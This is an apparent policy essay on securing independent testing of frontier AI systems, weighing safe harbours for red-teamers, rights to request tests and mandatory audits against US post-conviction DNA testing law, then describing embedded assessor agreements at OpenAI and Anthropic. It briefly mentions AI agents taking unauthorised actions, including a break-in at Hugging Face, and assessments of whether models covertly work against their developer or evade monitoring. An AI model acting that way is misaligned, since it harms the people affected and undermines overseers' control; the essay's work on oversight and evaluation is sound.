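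A **safe harbour** would protect people who test products already on the market. Shayne Longpre and others proposed one in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2024. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) Developers could sue researchers or suspend their accounts, often with no formal appeal, and gave only a small, selected group legal permission to test. More than 200 researchers signed an accompanying open letter blaming such policies for a "chilling effect" on research, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*.

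The open letter's signatories asked companies to give legal protection to good-faith research that follows established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. They also asked for independent reviewers, rather than the companies, to assess researchers' applications for access. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes both requests.

The response was modest. Computerworld's Lucas Mearian reported that OpenAI, after seeing an early draft, extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The researchers said other companies had suspended accounts or changed their terms to deter some kinds of evaluation. Speakers at the October 2024 workshop were still asking for legal protection. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the next steps, but only for testers who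 follow best practice, so that the protection does not excuse careless ones.

This right would protect any good-faith researcher from punishment by the developer, but would not entitle them to any help. Someone who doubted the 1-in-1,000 claim could try to provoke unauthorised actions in the public product, inside an isolated environment, without risking a ban. But they would have to pay for the runs and could test only the public product.

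A **right of qualified requesters** would go further, because the developer would have to cooperate. The closest precedent among these proposals is the 2024 letter's request for independent reviewers. However, the signatories wanted companies to adopt it voluntarily, and it concerned researchers' access rather than the power to order a particular test. A legal right might belong to expert researchers, business customers and anyone a system has harmed, and a regulator or court would enforce it against the developer. After the break-in, for example, Hugging Face could have asked for a tester not chosen by OpenAI to check whether OpenAI's agents would do the same thing again.

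Directing the request at the developer makes sense even when another company sold the product that caused the harm, because the developer controls the model's basic behaviour and has the internal versions and records. The right would add less for open-weight models, which anyone can already download and test without permission, though outsiders may still lack documents about how the developer trained them.

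A **universal duty**, like the one in Illinois, applies without a request, and the state enforces it on the public's behalf. Members of the public benefit from the duty but hold no right unless the statute also lets them sue. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act partly because its outside verifiers would create a market for independent expertise. Most people who understand frontier AI safety now work for the developers. Brundage and colleagues argue for including every developer because, if only careful ones pay for audits, their less careful competitors avoid the expense and the public remains exposed to the weakest companies.

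Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. But Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. I expect a legal duty to have both effects, with the balance depending on how much the statute specifies.

The strongest case is for combining these versions. Scheduled audits would cover developers whom nobody suspects, requests could be used to investigate doubts that arise between audits, and a safe harbour would protect the researchers whose experiments raised those doubts.

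### What the researchers and governments asked for in 2026

On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The total later passed 200, according to Transluce's *Governance*. They want all frontier companies to embed independent evaluators who would assess their systems, serious incidents and safety practices, under at least five conditions:

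1. Frontier companies do not own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings. The evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company gets a limited time to redact, and only for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
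4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding arrangements assure evaluators that their money will continue.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories addressed companies rather than legislators. They want conditions like these codified and enforced, but they did not propose a statute. None of the five conditions gives an outsider the right to request a test or stops the company from choosing its evaluators.

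Some signatories lead organisations that would do this testing, and critics have questioned their independence. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that much of the forum's membership shares funders and staff with the AI industry. The letter cites the forum's own standard, AEF-1, as an example of suitable terms. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. The objection about leverage supports the case for a legal right, because an evaluator with guaranteed access would not need the company to invite it back. A law that let the developer choose a new auditor every year would leave the developer with that leverage.

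Governments made a broader appeal three days after the letter, in a joint statement that Finland and Norway led. It began with the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and Jefferson Public Radio later put its support at nearly 30 countries. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

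- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

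The "mandatory" testing would be part of protocols that companies write, and the leaders do not say who would compel a company to include it. They also do not give anyone a right to request a test.

In November, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, went a little further. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they committed to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, which also noted that enforcement was unclear.

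### Floods, leaks and small developers

A guaranteed right could overwhelm developers with requests if it took the form of a requester's right. A safe harbour avoids this problem because researchers do the work themselves, and a universal duty avoids it because the law sets the number of audits. If 100 people a year each used a requester's right to obtain a test as expensive as an AAL-1 audit, the tests would cost $30 million to $60 million, or 6% to 12% of annual revenue for a developer at Illinois's $500 million threshold. Testing a single claim should cost less than a full audit, but competitors and campaigners would have reasons to request tests they did not need.

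Supporters can answer most of this with procedural rules. An independent reviewer could reject unqualified requesters and combine requests about the same claim, and publishing each result would save others from asking again. The reviewer could also make requesters pay for computing time, though that would favour rich ones. None of these rules requires requesters to show that the claim is probably false. Restricting who may ask limits the number of requests, but I doubt it would be enough for a popular model with thousands of qualified doubters. The reviewer would then need some way to rank their requests.

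Leaks are a harder problem. Reuters reports that developers worry embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. A careless account of a dangerous capability could also help someone use it. The usual answer is to control where auditors work and what information they can take away. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a "clean team" examines confidential records but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. They also suggest dividing an audit so that no auditor sees everything, and penalising anyone who mishandles information. An auditor could report that a model gives usable instructions for a weapon without publishing the instructions.

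This seems adequate for black-box tests, which reveal little about how a model works. It is less reassuring for white-box access, because every additional person or machine with access to the weights could be used to steal them. Developers could also use secrecy to hide unfavorable results as well as protect trade secrets. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. So a right to testing would need someone other than the developer to settle disputes over redactions.

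Cost matters most for small companies. At the prices above, an AAL-1 audit would cost a developer earning $500 million a year about 0.1% of its revenue, but would cost a start-up earning $5 million 6% to 12%. The Illinois and federal thresholds exempt the start-up, which works if small companies have weak models. Brundage and colleagues instead define the frontier by capability, and would include any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. A small company that reached that level cheaply could be as dangerous as a large one, and might have fewer people working on safety.

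Supporters who want to include such a company need someone else to pay for its audit. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money for evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. She mainly wanted to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, as bond issuers shopped for ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. But a fund that charged companies according to their revenue could also pay for the start-up.

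## The case for conditions, as worked out in post-conviction DNA testing law

A reviewer who faced thousands of requests to test AI systems would need a way to choose among them, and American courts have been choosing among requests to test DNA evidence for more than 25 years. The person asking is usually in prison for a serious crime such as rape or murder. The state may still have a swab, a bloodstained shirt or a few hairs in storage, and the prisoner says a modern test would show that the DNA is somebody else's. But the state controls the evidence, and prosecutors tend to oppose testing. They cite the evidence that led to the conviction and the importance of finality, according to KCUR's *Missouri man said DNA test could prove his innocence* (2026).

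All 50 states and the federal government now let prisoners request a DNA test (Law360, *DNA Can Prove Your Innocence — If They Let You Test It*), but many set demanding conditions. The most important is usually that a favorable result would have changed the outcome of the case.

### The ten federal requirements

Congress passed the federal DNA testing law, 18 U.S.C. § 3600, in 2004. It covers people sentenced to prison or death for a federal crime. The court "shall order" the test if it finds that all ten requirements apply, so a judge cannot turn down an applicant who meets them.

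1. The applicant swears, under penalty of perjury, that they are innocent of the crime, or of another offence that counted against them at sentencing.
2. The authorities obtained the evidence while investigating or prosecuting that crime.
3. Nobody has DNA-tested the evidence before, and the applicant did not knowingly leave it out of an earlier request. If there has been a test, the applicant must propose a newer method that can reveal substantially more.
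4. The government still has the evidence, and has stored it well enough to ensure that nobody has swapped, contaminated or altered it in a way that matters to the test.
5. The proposed test is reasonable in scope and scientifically sound.
6. The applicant has a theory of the case that would establish their innocence and is consistent with any affirmative defence they raised at trial. Someone who told the jury they killed in self-defence cannot now claim to have been in another city.
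7. If there was a trial, the identity of the perpetrator was at issue in it.
8. The test "may produce new material evidence" that would support the applicant's theory and raise a reasonable probability that they did not commit the crime.
9. The applicant agrees to give a DNA sample for comparison.
10. The request is timely. The law presumes that a request within three years of conviction is in time and that a later one is not (older cases had until 2009), but a judge can excuse a late request for good cause.

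A judge can check most of these from a short file. The seventh mainly excludes cases in which a DNA result would not help decide guilt. If a man told the jury that he had sex with the accuser and that she consented, finding his DNA on a swab would add nothing. The eighth is much harder to check because the judge has to predict what unknown evidence would show. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Pitera*, Thomas Pitera wanted six items tested. The trial judge refused because the tests would not raise a reasonable probability that Pitera was innocent of the murder in question, and the appeals court agreed.

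Applicants also risk penalties by asking for a test. If the DNA turns out to be theirs, the government can ask the court to charge them for the test and to decide whether they lied about being innocent. If the court finds that they lied, it can hold them in contempt, and the prison service can take away credit for good conduct. A separate conviction for lying in the proceedings adds at least three years to the sentence. These penalties should deter some guilty prisoners without requiring innocent ones to prove anything in advance, though they are unlikely to deter someone already facing execution.

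The government also has duties. It must generally preserve biological evidence while the law allows a request, and anyone who destroys such evidence to prevent a test can go to prison for up to five years. The government pays for the test if the applicant is poor. The FBI normally does the testing, and the court, the applicant and the government get the results at the same time. If the DNA belongs to someone else and the profile is good enough, the court must have it compared with the national DNA database. A match can make a result decisive when it would otherwise only have helped the applicant's case.

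Even a favourable result does not free the prisoner. To get a new trial, the prisoner must show by "compelling evidence", taking everything in the case together, that it would end in acquittal. Getting a test is therefore easier than overturning a conviction, which makes sense because ordering a test commits the court to very little.

### How New York, California and Texas word the condition

Under the New York law quoted in the Appellate Division's *People v Pinckney*, a judge must order a DNA test if there is a reasonable probability that the verdict would have been more favourable to the defendant had the original trial included the results. Judges can apply this standard to each item separately. In a case described in New York Appellate Digest's *Motion for DNA Testing of Certain Trial Evidence* (2017), the appeals court held that a defendant should get tests of two blood samples, a bloody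 sweater and any scrapings from the dead person's fingernails, but not of hair and fibres.

California's law, which began as *SB 1342* (2000), uses nearly the same standard but covers the "verdict or sentence". That matters to a death row prisoner who took part in a robbery but says someone else did the killing. DNA evidence might not clear that prisoner of murder, but it could have persuaded a jury to choose life imprisonment.

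Texas is stricter. Its statute, the Texas Code of Criminal Procedure's *Motion for Forensic DNA Testing*, requires the prisoner to establish "by a preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) that they would not have been convicted if the test had produced exculpatory results. The law used to require only a preponderance of evidence that "a reasonable probability exists" of that outcome, but the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1011* removed those words in 2003. The Legislature explained that a 2002 decision by the state's highest criminal court, *Kutzner v. State*, had shown a need to clarify how the testing law should work.

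To see what the change did, suppose a judge thinks a favourable DNA result would have given the prisoner a 30% chance of acquittal. That is too low in Texas but would probably be enough in New York or California, although courts do not put a number on "reasonable probability".

| Law | To get the test | After a favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Reasonable probability that the applicant did not commit the crime | New trial if compelling evidence shows that it would end in acquittal |
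| New York | Reasonable probability of a more favourable verdict | Court may set the conviction aside on the same standard |
| California | Reasonable probability of a more favourable verdict or sentence | Separate rules on new trials and other relief |
| Texas | More likely than not that the person would not have been convicted | Finding on whether it is "reasonably probable" that the person would not have been convicted |

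Texas law has its standards backwards, because it demands more certainty about an imagined test result than about a real one. Once the results are in, the judge decides only whether it is "reasonably probable" that the person would not have been convicted. Our 30% prisoner might meet that standard but would never get the results needed to try. The mismatch matters a little less than it seems, because the judge's finding does not release anyone and the prisoner must still ask for relief by another route.

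Texas makes one exception, for prisoners whose evidence was tested by a laboratory that stopped DNA testing after an audit by the state's Forensic Science Commission found faulty practices. If the testing took place during the faulty period, the prisoner can have it redone without showing that a new result would have changed the verdict. The evidence must still be usable, and identity must be an issue in the case. The legislature evidently considered the laboratory's faulty practices sufficient reason to retest.

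### Where "reasonable probability" comes from

The phrase "reasonable probability" comes from two Supreme Court cases. Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a defendant whose lawyer performed badly must show a reasonable probability that the result would have been different with competent help to have the conviction overturned. The Court defined this as "a probability sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome", which can be less than even odds. A year later, in *United States v. Bagley*, it applied the same standard to cases where prosecutors had withheld evidence that would have helped the defence.

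The California Supreme Court, in *Richardson v. Super. Ct* (2008), decided that the words mean the same thing in California's DNA law. Charles Richardson was on death row for the murder of an 11-year-old girl and wanted tests of four hairs from the case. The court said a prisoner needs "a reasonable chance and not merely an abstract possibility" of a better result. It rejected Richardson's argument that something less would do if it undermined confidence in the verdict, because the *Strickland* standard itself concerns the chance of a different result.

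When the legislature was drafting the law, California's Attorney General wanted courts to order a test only if it could settle the question of innocence. The bill's author thought that too narrow. A prisoner therefore has to show that the test is relevant to who committed the crime and that a favorable result would have had a reasonable chance of changing the verdict or sentence, but not that it would prove innocence.

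The standard is harder to apply to DNA testing, however. A judge in a *Bagley* case can read the document the prosecution withheld and consider what a jury would have made of it, but a judge in a DNA case has to assume a test result because nobody has seen one.

### The chance of a result and its effect

Judges generally assume that the DNA test will favour the prisoner, and then consider the probability that this result would have led to a better verdict. They do not consider how likely the test is to favour the prisoner.

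Texas's law explicitly requires courts to assume a favourable result, since the prisoner must show what would have happened "if exculpatory results had been obtained". California's law is less explicit, but in *Richardson* the court said the trial judge's task was to weigh the trial evidence against DNA testing "presumably favorable to defendant". Federal law requires that the test "may" produce evidence that "would" raise a reasonable probability of innocence, so a favourable result only has to be possible.

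New York's wording is the least clear because it mentions "the results" without saying whether they favour the defendant. The natural reading is that the judge assumes they do. Otherwise, strong evidence of guilt would defeat most requests by making a match likely.

There is a good reason not to make DNA testing conditional on the chance of a favourable result. To estimate that chance, a judge would have to estimate how likely the prisoner is to be guilty, and a jury has already found the prisoner guilty. The innocent prisoners least likely to get a test would be those against whom the evidence at trial had looked strongest.

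The laws do take some account of whether the test will produce a readable result. For example, a Texas court must find a "reasonable likelihood" that the item contains material suitable for testing. But this finding concerns the condition of the item, such as a shirt or a belt, and does not depend on whose DNA is on it.

Two hypothetical cases show how much the distinction matters. In both, the judge estimates from the trial evidence that the prisoner is 95% likely to be guilty, and the prisoner's DNA would not be on the item if he were innocent.

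In the first case, one stranger raped a woman, and the state has a swab containing semen. If the prisoner is guilty, his DNA will almost certainly match, but we can assume a 1% chance that it won't because of, say, a sample mix-up. The chance that the test will exclude him is therefore only about 6% (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05). But if it did exclude him, the probability of his guilt would fall from 95% to about 16%, and a jury that knew this should have acquitted him.

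In the second case, three masked men robbed a shop, and one of them, nobody knows which, bled on a glove. Even if the prisoner was one of the robbers, there is a two-in-three chance that the blood is not his. The test has about a 68% chance of excluding him, but an exclusion would lower the probability of his guilt only from 95% to about 93%.

A court should therefore order the first test and can reasonably refuse the second, even though a favourable result is more than eleven times as likely in the second case. A judge who confused the two questions would refuse the first test and order the second. The decision in the second case could change if, for example, the prosecutor had told the jury that the prisoner wore the glove, or if the blood matched a known robber who always worked with the same two partners.

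Ruben Gutierrez's case in Texas resembles the second example. Prosecutors say he and two other men robbed 85-year-old Escolastica Harrison of about $600,000 in 1998, and that he stabbed her with a screwdriver, according to The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court rules in favor of Texas death row inmate* (2025). He says DNA testing would show he did not kill her. Prosecutors reply that someone else's DNA would not clear him, because there may have been several killers. Texas law also allows a jury to convict someone who assisted in a violent crime they knew could turn deadly. Gutierrez mainly wants to avoid the death penalty, but the state's highest criminal court held in 2011 that prisoners can get a test only to challenge their conviction, not their sentence. California's law, which covers the "verdict or sentence," would at least have let him make the argument.

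The strength of the other evidence still matters under this approach, because it affects how a favourable result would have affected the verdict. Judges have the most room for error in assessing this. In *Richardson*, four hairs were the only physical evidence connecting Richardson to the crime, and at trial the prosecutor had called them "very, very compelling evidence" of guilt. When Richardson asked to have them tested, the prosecution argued that the hairs would make no difference even if they were not his. The trial judge accepted this, and the California Supreme Court found no abuse of discretion. The court had serious reasons. Several of Richardson's statements pointed to his guilt, and the prosecution's own hair experts had disagreed about two of the four hairs, so the jury may not have relied on them much.

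But confessions can be false. Bruce Godschalk confessed to two rapes in Pennsylvania, and the state courts refused him a DNA test partly because of that confession. A federal judge later ordered the test, and in 2002 the results cleared him.

California appeals courts sometimes overrule trial judges who refuse DNA testing. Michael Jointer, who was serving 34 years to life for an armed robbery, asked for a test of a water bottle left at the scene. In 2013, an appeals court decided that Jointer had met the standard for testing and that the trial judge had abused his discretion by refusing, according to the opinion published by Justia.

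### What the Supreme Court has left to the states

William Osborne, a prisoner in Alaska convicted of kidnapping and sexual assault, sued for access to evidence from his case, claiming a constitutional right to test it, separate from any right under these statutes. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled against him 5 to 4 in *District Attorney's Office v. Osborne*.

Chief Justice Roberts accepted that DNA has an "unparalleled ability" to prove guilt or innocence. But he wrote that this could not mean every conviction involving biological evidence was "suddenly in doubt", as the ABA Journal's *Divided Court Rejects Convict's DNA Access Claim* reports. According to EPIC's *Supreme Court Rejects DNA Access to Prove Innocence* (2009), he saw the challenge as using DNA without unnecessarily upsetting the established criminal justice system, a task he thought belonged mainly to legislatures. He also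 worried that a constitutional right would soon have federal judges deciding details such as how long states must keep evidence.

Osborne's trial lawyer had made a tactical choice not to seek a more precise DNA test. Justice Alito also argued that a defendant who makes such a choice should not be able to demand the test after losing. The third federal requirement reflects a similar concern, though it covers only earlier requests made after conviction.

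Justice Stevens, who wrote the main dissent, drew the opposite conclusion from the legislatures' actions. By then 46 states and the federal government had passed testing laws, and three more states gave similar access through their courts. Stevens thought this supported recognising a right, according to extracts published by National Review. He also argued that a limited right would still let states set their own procedures, as long as these were not arbitrary. FindLaw's commentary *Supreme Court Finds No Right to Post Conviction DNA Tests* makes his point more sharply, arguing that the real question is by what right a prosecutor can refuse a test that might identify whoever committed the crime.

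Neither side wanted a test for everyone who asked. They disagreed about who should protect prisoners when a state's conditions are unreasonable. The majority left room for a narrow constitutional challenge. A state that lets prisoners prove their innocence with new evidence can still violate the Constitution if its procedures are "fundamentally inadequate" for that purpose.

Three Texas death row prisoners have since won Supreme Court cases about using that opening. In *Skinner v. Switzer* (2011), the Court held that a prisoner can challenge the state's testing procedures in a federal civil rights lawsuit. In *Reed v. Goertz* (2023), it ruled that Rodney Reed had filed such a lawsuit in time. *Gutierrez v. Saenz* (2025) concerned standing, the requirement that a lawsuit must be able to help the person who brings it. In an opinion by Southwick (2024), a federal appeals court had dismissed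 Gutierrez's case for lack of standing, reasoning that the prosecutor would probably refuse the test even if Gutierrez won. The Supreme Court reversed by 6 votes to 3 (SCOTUSblog, *Gutierrez v. Saenz*).

Justice Alito, dissenting, agreed with the appeals court that a victory was very unlikely to lead to a DNA test. Four days later, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) ordered the appeals court to reconsider the case of another prisoner, David Wood, in light of *Gutierrez*.

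None of these victories guaranteed a test, because all three were about whether a prisoner could sue. Gutierrez's underlying challenge is to the preponderance standard. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2021), he argues that Texas courts have made the standard "virtually impossible to meet" and that it has judges assess evidence before it exists. The district court agreed with him that one limitation in the Texas law was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on that question.

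Reed's case shows that a procedural victory may achieve little. He was sentenced to death in 1998 for the rape and murder of Stacey Stites. DNA from semen linked him to Stites, but he says that they were having an affair and that her fiancé, a police officer named Jimmy Fennell, killed her. The killer strangled her with her own belt for three to four minutes, so the belt may well carry the killer's DNA. Reed asked for a test in 2014, and his lawyer offered to pay.

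The Texas courts refused DNA testing of the belt because lawyers, court staff and possibly jurors had handled it without gloves. The law requires that the evidence not have been materially altered, and the courts treated contamination as alteration. The state trial judge also concluded that favourable results would probably not have changed the verdict, according to Davis Vanguard's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Texas Death Row Man's DNA Appeal* (2026).

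After the 2023 ruling, Reed's lawsuit went back to the federal appeals court, which upheld the contamination rule in 2025. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. Three justices dissented, and Sotomayor (2026) wrote for them in *Reed v. Goertz* that the appeals court had never properly dealt with Reed's argument that modern laboratories can get reliable results from contaminated evidence. A former lead forensic scientist at the Texas Department of Public Safety had told the courts that analysts could include or exclude Reed or Fennell with more than 95% accuracy, even from the most complex contaminated profile they can still interpret.

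Reed is still seeking more DNA testing. In August 2026, two organisations and 29 current and former prosecutors and law enforcement officials urged Texas's highest criminal court to allow it, according to Davis Vanguard's *New Evidence Challenges Rodney Reed Death Penalty Conviction* (2026).

### What the numbers can show

DNA has played a role in overturning 560 convictions nationwide since 2000, according to National Registry of Exonerations figures that KCUR reports. That is about 21 a year. Missouri accounts for 14 of the 560, but none since 2020.

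The figure includes cases in which no judge had to apply a threshold, because prosecutors can agree to a test. Martin Santillan spent about 25 years in prison in Texas for a murder outside a Dallas nightclub. Earlier DNA tests had been inconclusive, but investigators reopened the case in 2021 and ordered another test of a hockey jersey found near the scene. The new test helped them identify another man, Michael Nevarez, who later pleaded guilty, according to CBS News' *Man sentenced in 1997 Deep Ellum murder that wrongfully imprisoned another*.

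To judge whether the conditions are too strict, we would also need to know how many requests courts refuse and how often the tests they order confirm guilt, and the count of exonerations shows neither. In 2004 Congress told the Attorney General to track how many federal requests were made, how many led to tests and how many led to relief, but most prisoners are in state systems. Even complete records would not show how many refused tests would have cleared someone, which is the most important number.

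KCUR's report, produced by The Marshall Project, describes some of what the totals leave out. Missouri executed Lance Shockley two days before the date set for proceedings on his request for a DNA test. Lamar McVay, who is serving 30 years for robbery, filed his request in September 2022 and was still waiting for a ruling in March 2026. Patty Prewitt still has a murder conviction but cannot get a test, because the governor commuted her sentence in 2024 and the law covers only people in prison. A court refused John Caudill's request partly because he could not show that the authorities had kept the evidence from his 1992 trial, although police generally do not have to say what they have without a court order.

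### How strong the case for conditions is

The argument from finality is that a convicted person has already had a lawyer and a jury, and the state has had to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. At some point the victim's family should be able to stop going to court. If every prisoner could reopen the evidence whenever laboratory methods improved, few convictions for violent crime would ever be settled.

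Guilty prisoners also have reasons to ask for tests. A request may delay an execution, which is why Texas requires prisoners to show that delay is not their purpose. An ambiguous result may also help them. Darlie Routier is on death row in Texas for murdering her five-year-old son. According to FOX 4's *Darlie Routier Appeal*, tests ordered in 2021 found DNA from an unknown man on a sock from an alley near her home, along with her own DNA and that of her two dead sons. Her lawyer argues that she should get a new trial because of this finding and other claims. The unknown man may be the killer or may have nothing to do with the crime, and the authorities may never identify him.

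Every test also uses laboratory time that could go to an unsolved case, and some tests, such as the one on the glove in the invented robbery, are pointless. It is reasonable to make a prisoner explain what a test could achieve before the state pays for it.

These are good reasons for having some condition, but much weaker reasons for the conditions that courts apply. A DNA test does not overturn a verdict, and a match with the prisoner makes the verdict more secure. The majority in *Richardson* accepted that requesting a test is different from requesting relief, but allowed a judge to refuse the test by weighing the whole case against the result of a test that had not been run.

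Cost can also be a reason to allow testing. Justice Ming Chin, dissenting in *Richardson*, noted that the dispute over four hairs had already lasted four years. The parties had litigated it in two courts, and the judges had reviewed a massive trial record. He thought this had "undoubtedly been far more expensive" than testing the hairs. Saving the state's money is an even weaker reason to refuse testing when the prisoner offers to pay, as Reed did.

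The most serious objection is that the condition relies on judges' confidence in old evidence, which DNA testing has repeatedly shown to be misplaced. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University who studies wrongful convictions, told Law360 that DNA testing has shown our ideas about "finality and strength of evidence" to be "quite fallible and limited". Everyone eventually learns when a judge has ordered an unnecessary test, but usually nobody finds out when a judge has wrongly refused one, so courts will tend to become too strict.

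The best answer to these objections is a condition that takes judges less work to apply. Chin would have had judges make a preliminary assessment from the written arguments instead of reviewing the entire trial. If the evidence played a significant role at trial, and the results could contradict the prosecution's theory about it, the court would order the test. Only Chief Justice Ronald George joined his opinion. Under Chin's approach, Richardson would have had the hairs tested, because the prosecutor had told the jury that they were compelling evidence. The prisoner who wanted the glove tested would still be refused, unless the prosecutor had said that the prisoner wore it.

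## The case for testing on terms agreed with the developer

A tester who has the developer's agreement does not need to win a case first, whereas Rodney Reed has been asking Texas to test a belt since 2014. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. Sixty-five days later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work at the company as embedded assessors. One of the four, Transluce, gives its start date as early December in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. That is about thirteen months before Illinois will require any developer to hire an auditor.

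### Why developers prefer agreements

Speed matters partly because nobody has settled how to test these systems. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many early evaluations treated a model like a chatbot and prompted it as a user would. A law written around those tests would suit today's agents badly, because an agent's results depend heavily on the tools it has. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI wants testers to disclose that tool access, along with the methods and resources they used to draw out a model's abilities. When testing methods improve, a developer and a tester can usually revise their contract much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

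Agreements can also match the type of assessment to the question. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of developers, wants its members to choose when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them, based on the model, its use, the risk and the assessors' qualifications. OpenAI did something like this for its open-weight models, gpt-oss, when it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain them to become dangerous in biology or cyber attacks. Testing this required large-scale training runs that few outsiders could carry out, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its own methods and results instead. They spent several weeks on the review and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the others, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A statute that required every auditor to run its own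 tests might have produced a weaker check.

A developer can also reasonably want to inspect a tester's security before granting it access. An embedded assessor may handle checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code and records of how the company's monitoring failed, and a leak of any of these could help an attacker. Attackers also target testers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

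Cooperation can also give testers more access than existing law would. The Illinois Act does not expressly let an auditor run the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by contrast, the participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, but work done with a developer's consent can still reflect badly on the developer. In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks of using AI to speed up its own research. The review alarmed some people in the field enough that they called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

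The security argument is a good reason to let developers vet testers and control the devices they use, but a much weaker one for letting developers choose the questions, because a regulator could decide what needs testing while the developer sets the security rules. Someone also has to write the terms, and some experts told Reuters that without standards or legislation, developers could dictate how outsiders examine their systems.

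### From the pledges to the negotiations

The September pledges went well beyond usual practice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators who could publish key findings without editorial control. Altman matched the proposal and promised "employee-like access". That phrase has no fixed meaning, but an employee can usually search internal documents, ask a colleague about them and follow up a surprising result without negotiating a new agreement.

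In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its earlier contracts with assessors. The contracts required assessors to get written approval before publishing research from their work. The contract terms and anything an unreleased model produced were confidential. Readers of an assessor's report might not have known what the assessor had agreed to leave out. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and said payment never depended on the results.

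On 22 September, OpenAI published details of its new promise in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document names four areas for assessment and seven principles. Under the document, each safety claim should state its conditions, assumptions and limits. By that standard, a developer claiming fewer than 1 unauthorised action in 1,000 "realistic" runs would have to say which tasks count as realistic. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity.

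Assessors would check whether the evidence in a safety case is sound and whether staff followed its conditions. They would also use grey-box access to try to break the safeguards. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Assessors and developers would agree on scope and access before testing began, so the assessor would already have less freedom than an employee.

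The contracts were harder to agree on than the principles. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over publication, which both disputed in part. Its sources said the companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October. The parties had discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. OpenAI said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

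Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In September, Anthropic said that it and Faculty were still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

### What OpenAI agreed with each assessor

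OpenAI's agreements are much more specific. The company says the assessors will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These resources vary by assessor.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main materials | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
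| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models, which it studies with its own tools | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A single training run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents | No published results on internal-only models |

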